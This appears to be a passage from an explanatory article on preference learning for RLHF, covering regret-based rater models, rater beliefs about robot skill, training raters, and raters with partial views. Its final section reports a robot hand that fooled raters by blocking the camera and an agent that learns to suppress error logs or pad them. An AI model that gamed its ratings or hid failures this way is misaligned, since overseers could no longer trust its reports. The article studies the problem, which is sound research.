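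Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' observation that learned rewards also credit behaviour that comes just before a reward as evidence that people anticipate future rewards. This is weak evidence, because Christiano and colleagues suggested it to explain a result with synthetic labels, which a program generated by comparing summed rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) also uses the bootstrapped return as its model of human choice.

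### Judging what the robot can manage

What happens after a clip also depends on the robot's skill. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If raters prefer it because they assume a perfect driver, training on their preferences could produce a mediocre driver that takes the cliff road and goes over the edge.

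Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about a robot affect their comparisons. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared the same kinds of clips, in which a car drove legally but either quickly or cautiously. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed inattentive participants and balanced the groups.

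Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally judge by what the robot will be able to do after training. In a simulation, they varied how often the robot moved at random and how often the rater believed it did. The table shows the average returns when the rater assumed a perfect robot and when the rater's belief was correct:

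| Random moves | Rater assumes none | Rater's belief is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs helped when the robot was clumsy, but not when it made only a few random moves. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the robot's current behaviour before asking for comparisons. The examples have to be representative, because a designer could steer the answers by choosing which videos to show.

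### When the learner treats regret as reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation for why methods based on summed reward work so well even if people judge partly by regret. These methods fit a number to each step so that the totals explain the rater's answers. If the rater judges by regret, each fitted number is the step's optimal advantage, which is the negative of its regret.

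On the six-cell path, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away from it has an advantage of −2, although both have a true reward of −1. A robot that uses the advantages as rewards still behaves correctly. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the robot maximizes its total reward by taking the best action each time. The task also becomes easier to learn, because the robot can tell that a step was bad without looking ahead.

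The danger again comes from the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined. Suppose the learner's numbers are all 1.5 too high. A step forward then earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5, so the robot gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it will keep doing this instead of leaving. In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared using the learned numbers as rewards with taking the action that has the highest number. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict the better approach from whether the robot could gain by moving in a loop and whether the best policy finishes the task.

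Advantages also apply only to the environment where the rater judged them. If someone opens a real gate at the dead end, a robot in cell 1 should use it. The true reward of −1 per step would lead it there, but the learned numbers are still negative for every step in that direction.

The same paper reinterprets how developers train language models. In a conversation with several turns, the usual method picks the response with the highest score and ignores later turns, which is strange if the score is a reward. If raters already consider where a response is likely to lead, the score is an advantage, and picking the highest is correct. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that reason in steps, arguing that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue.

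### Teaching raters to fit the model

Instead of looking for a model that fits people, a designer can train people to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game:

- **Showing the numbers:** Participants saw each clip's summed reward or its regret while comparing. Their choices moved towards whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it.
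- **Training:** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. Their answers then followed it more closely than those of untrained people.
- **Changing the question:** The researchers altered only the wording of the question. This had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

Showing people the numbers is not practical for a new task, because the designer would already need the reward function. Training them is more realistic, but closer agreement with a model did not always lead to better policies. When people were trained on regret, the regret model learned near-optimal behaviour from their answers more often. People trained on summed reward gave answers that matched the summed-reward model better, but those answers led to comparatively poor policies.

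Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge a different game involving a spaceship. The training in summed reward carried over, but the training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the instructions, and the researchers suspect these participants were tired. This is some evidence that judging by regret is demanding even on a small grid. The participants had learned the true rewards of both games, which raters of a real task would not know.

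### Raters who cannot see what happened

All of these models assume that the rater sees what the robot did. In 2017, OpenAI described a robot hand that earned good ratings by placing itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The raters may have wanted exactly what the designer wanted and known how to grasp an object, but the video was misleading.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem with an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. The raters see only a log of the output. Suppose the agent tries to install a program and fails. If the log shows the error, the attempt is worth −5 to the user. If the agent suppresses the error message, the log is empty and the attempt is worth −6, because the user will not know what to fix. An empty log could also mean that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0.

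A rater who thinks an empty log has a one in three chance of hiding an error values that log at −2 on average. The rater prefers the empty log to the visible error, so training rewards the agent for suppressing errors. The rater is reasoning sensibly from the log, and would prefer the visible error only if a hidden one seemed more than 83 percent likely.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent behaves in a way that leads raters to overestimate its return. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training favours whatever raters prefer.

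Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 if the agent works quietly and 5 if it fills the log with details the user has to read. A rater who doubts that a quiet installation succeeded may value it at less than 5, and the agent then learns to produce the longer log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. In their simulated example, the agent chose either detailed logging or no installation, depending on what the rater assumed about how the agent usually logs.

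### Why more answers do not help

In the park, a rater with β = 1 prefers route A to route B in 73 percent of comparisons. The observed share typically differs from this by about 4 percentage points with 100 answers, and by about 0.4 with 10,000. If the rater also answers at random 30 percent of the time, the share falls to 66 percent. A learner that does not account for the random answers then estimates w2 as −4.67 instead of −5, but still picks route A. A learner given the rate of random answers can recover −5.

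Now suppose the camera angle hides the flower bed on route B, so the two routes appear to have returns of −8 and −5 and the rater prefers route B in 95 percent of comparisons. As the number of answers grows, the learner's estimate of w2 approaches −1 with shrinking uncertainty, so the learned reward penalizes walking on flowers no more than walking on the path. Adding raters does not correct this error if they all watch the same film.

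*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar problem with people's attitudes to risk. Its simulated raters followed prospect theory, a psychological model of how people's choices between risky options depart from maximising expected utility. A learner that included prospect theory chose better actions as the number of comparisons increased, while one that assumed expected utility continued to do worse. When the simulated raters maximised expected utility, the simpler learner did best.

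Training can make consistent rating errors more harmful, because the agent searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward. If the camera cannot show depth, a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object can look successful every time, and an agent that tries enough movements is likely to find this behaviour. The agent cannot exploit a rater's random key-press mistakes in the same way, because they do not favour any particular behaviour.

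A learner could correct the error if it had an accurate model of what the rater sees. In the park, that model would have to include the fact that the camera hides the flower bed. The learner would then stop concluding that flowers are harmless, but it still couldn't learn the right penalty for them, because the rater's answers depend only on the number of steps. To find out the penalty, the designer has to film the route from another angle, much as OpenAI had to make depth visible before raters could judge the grasp.
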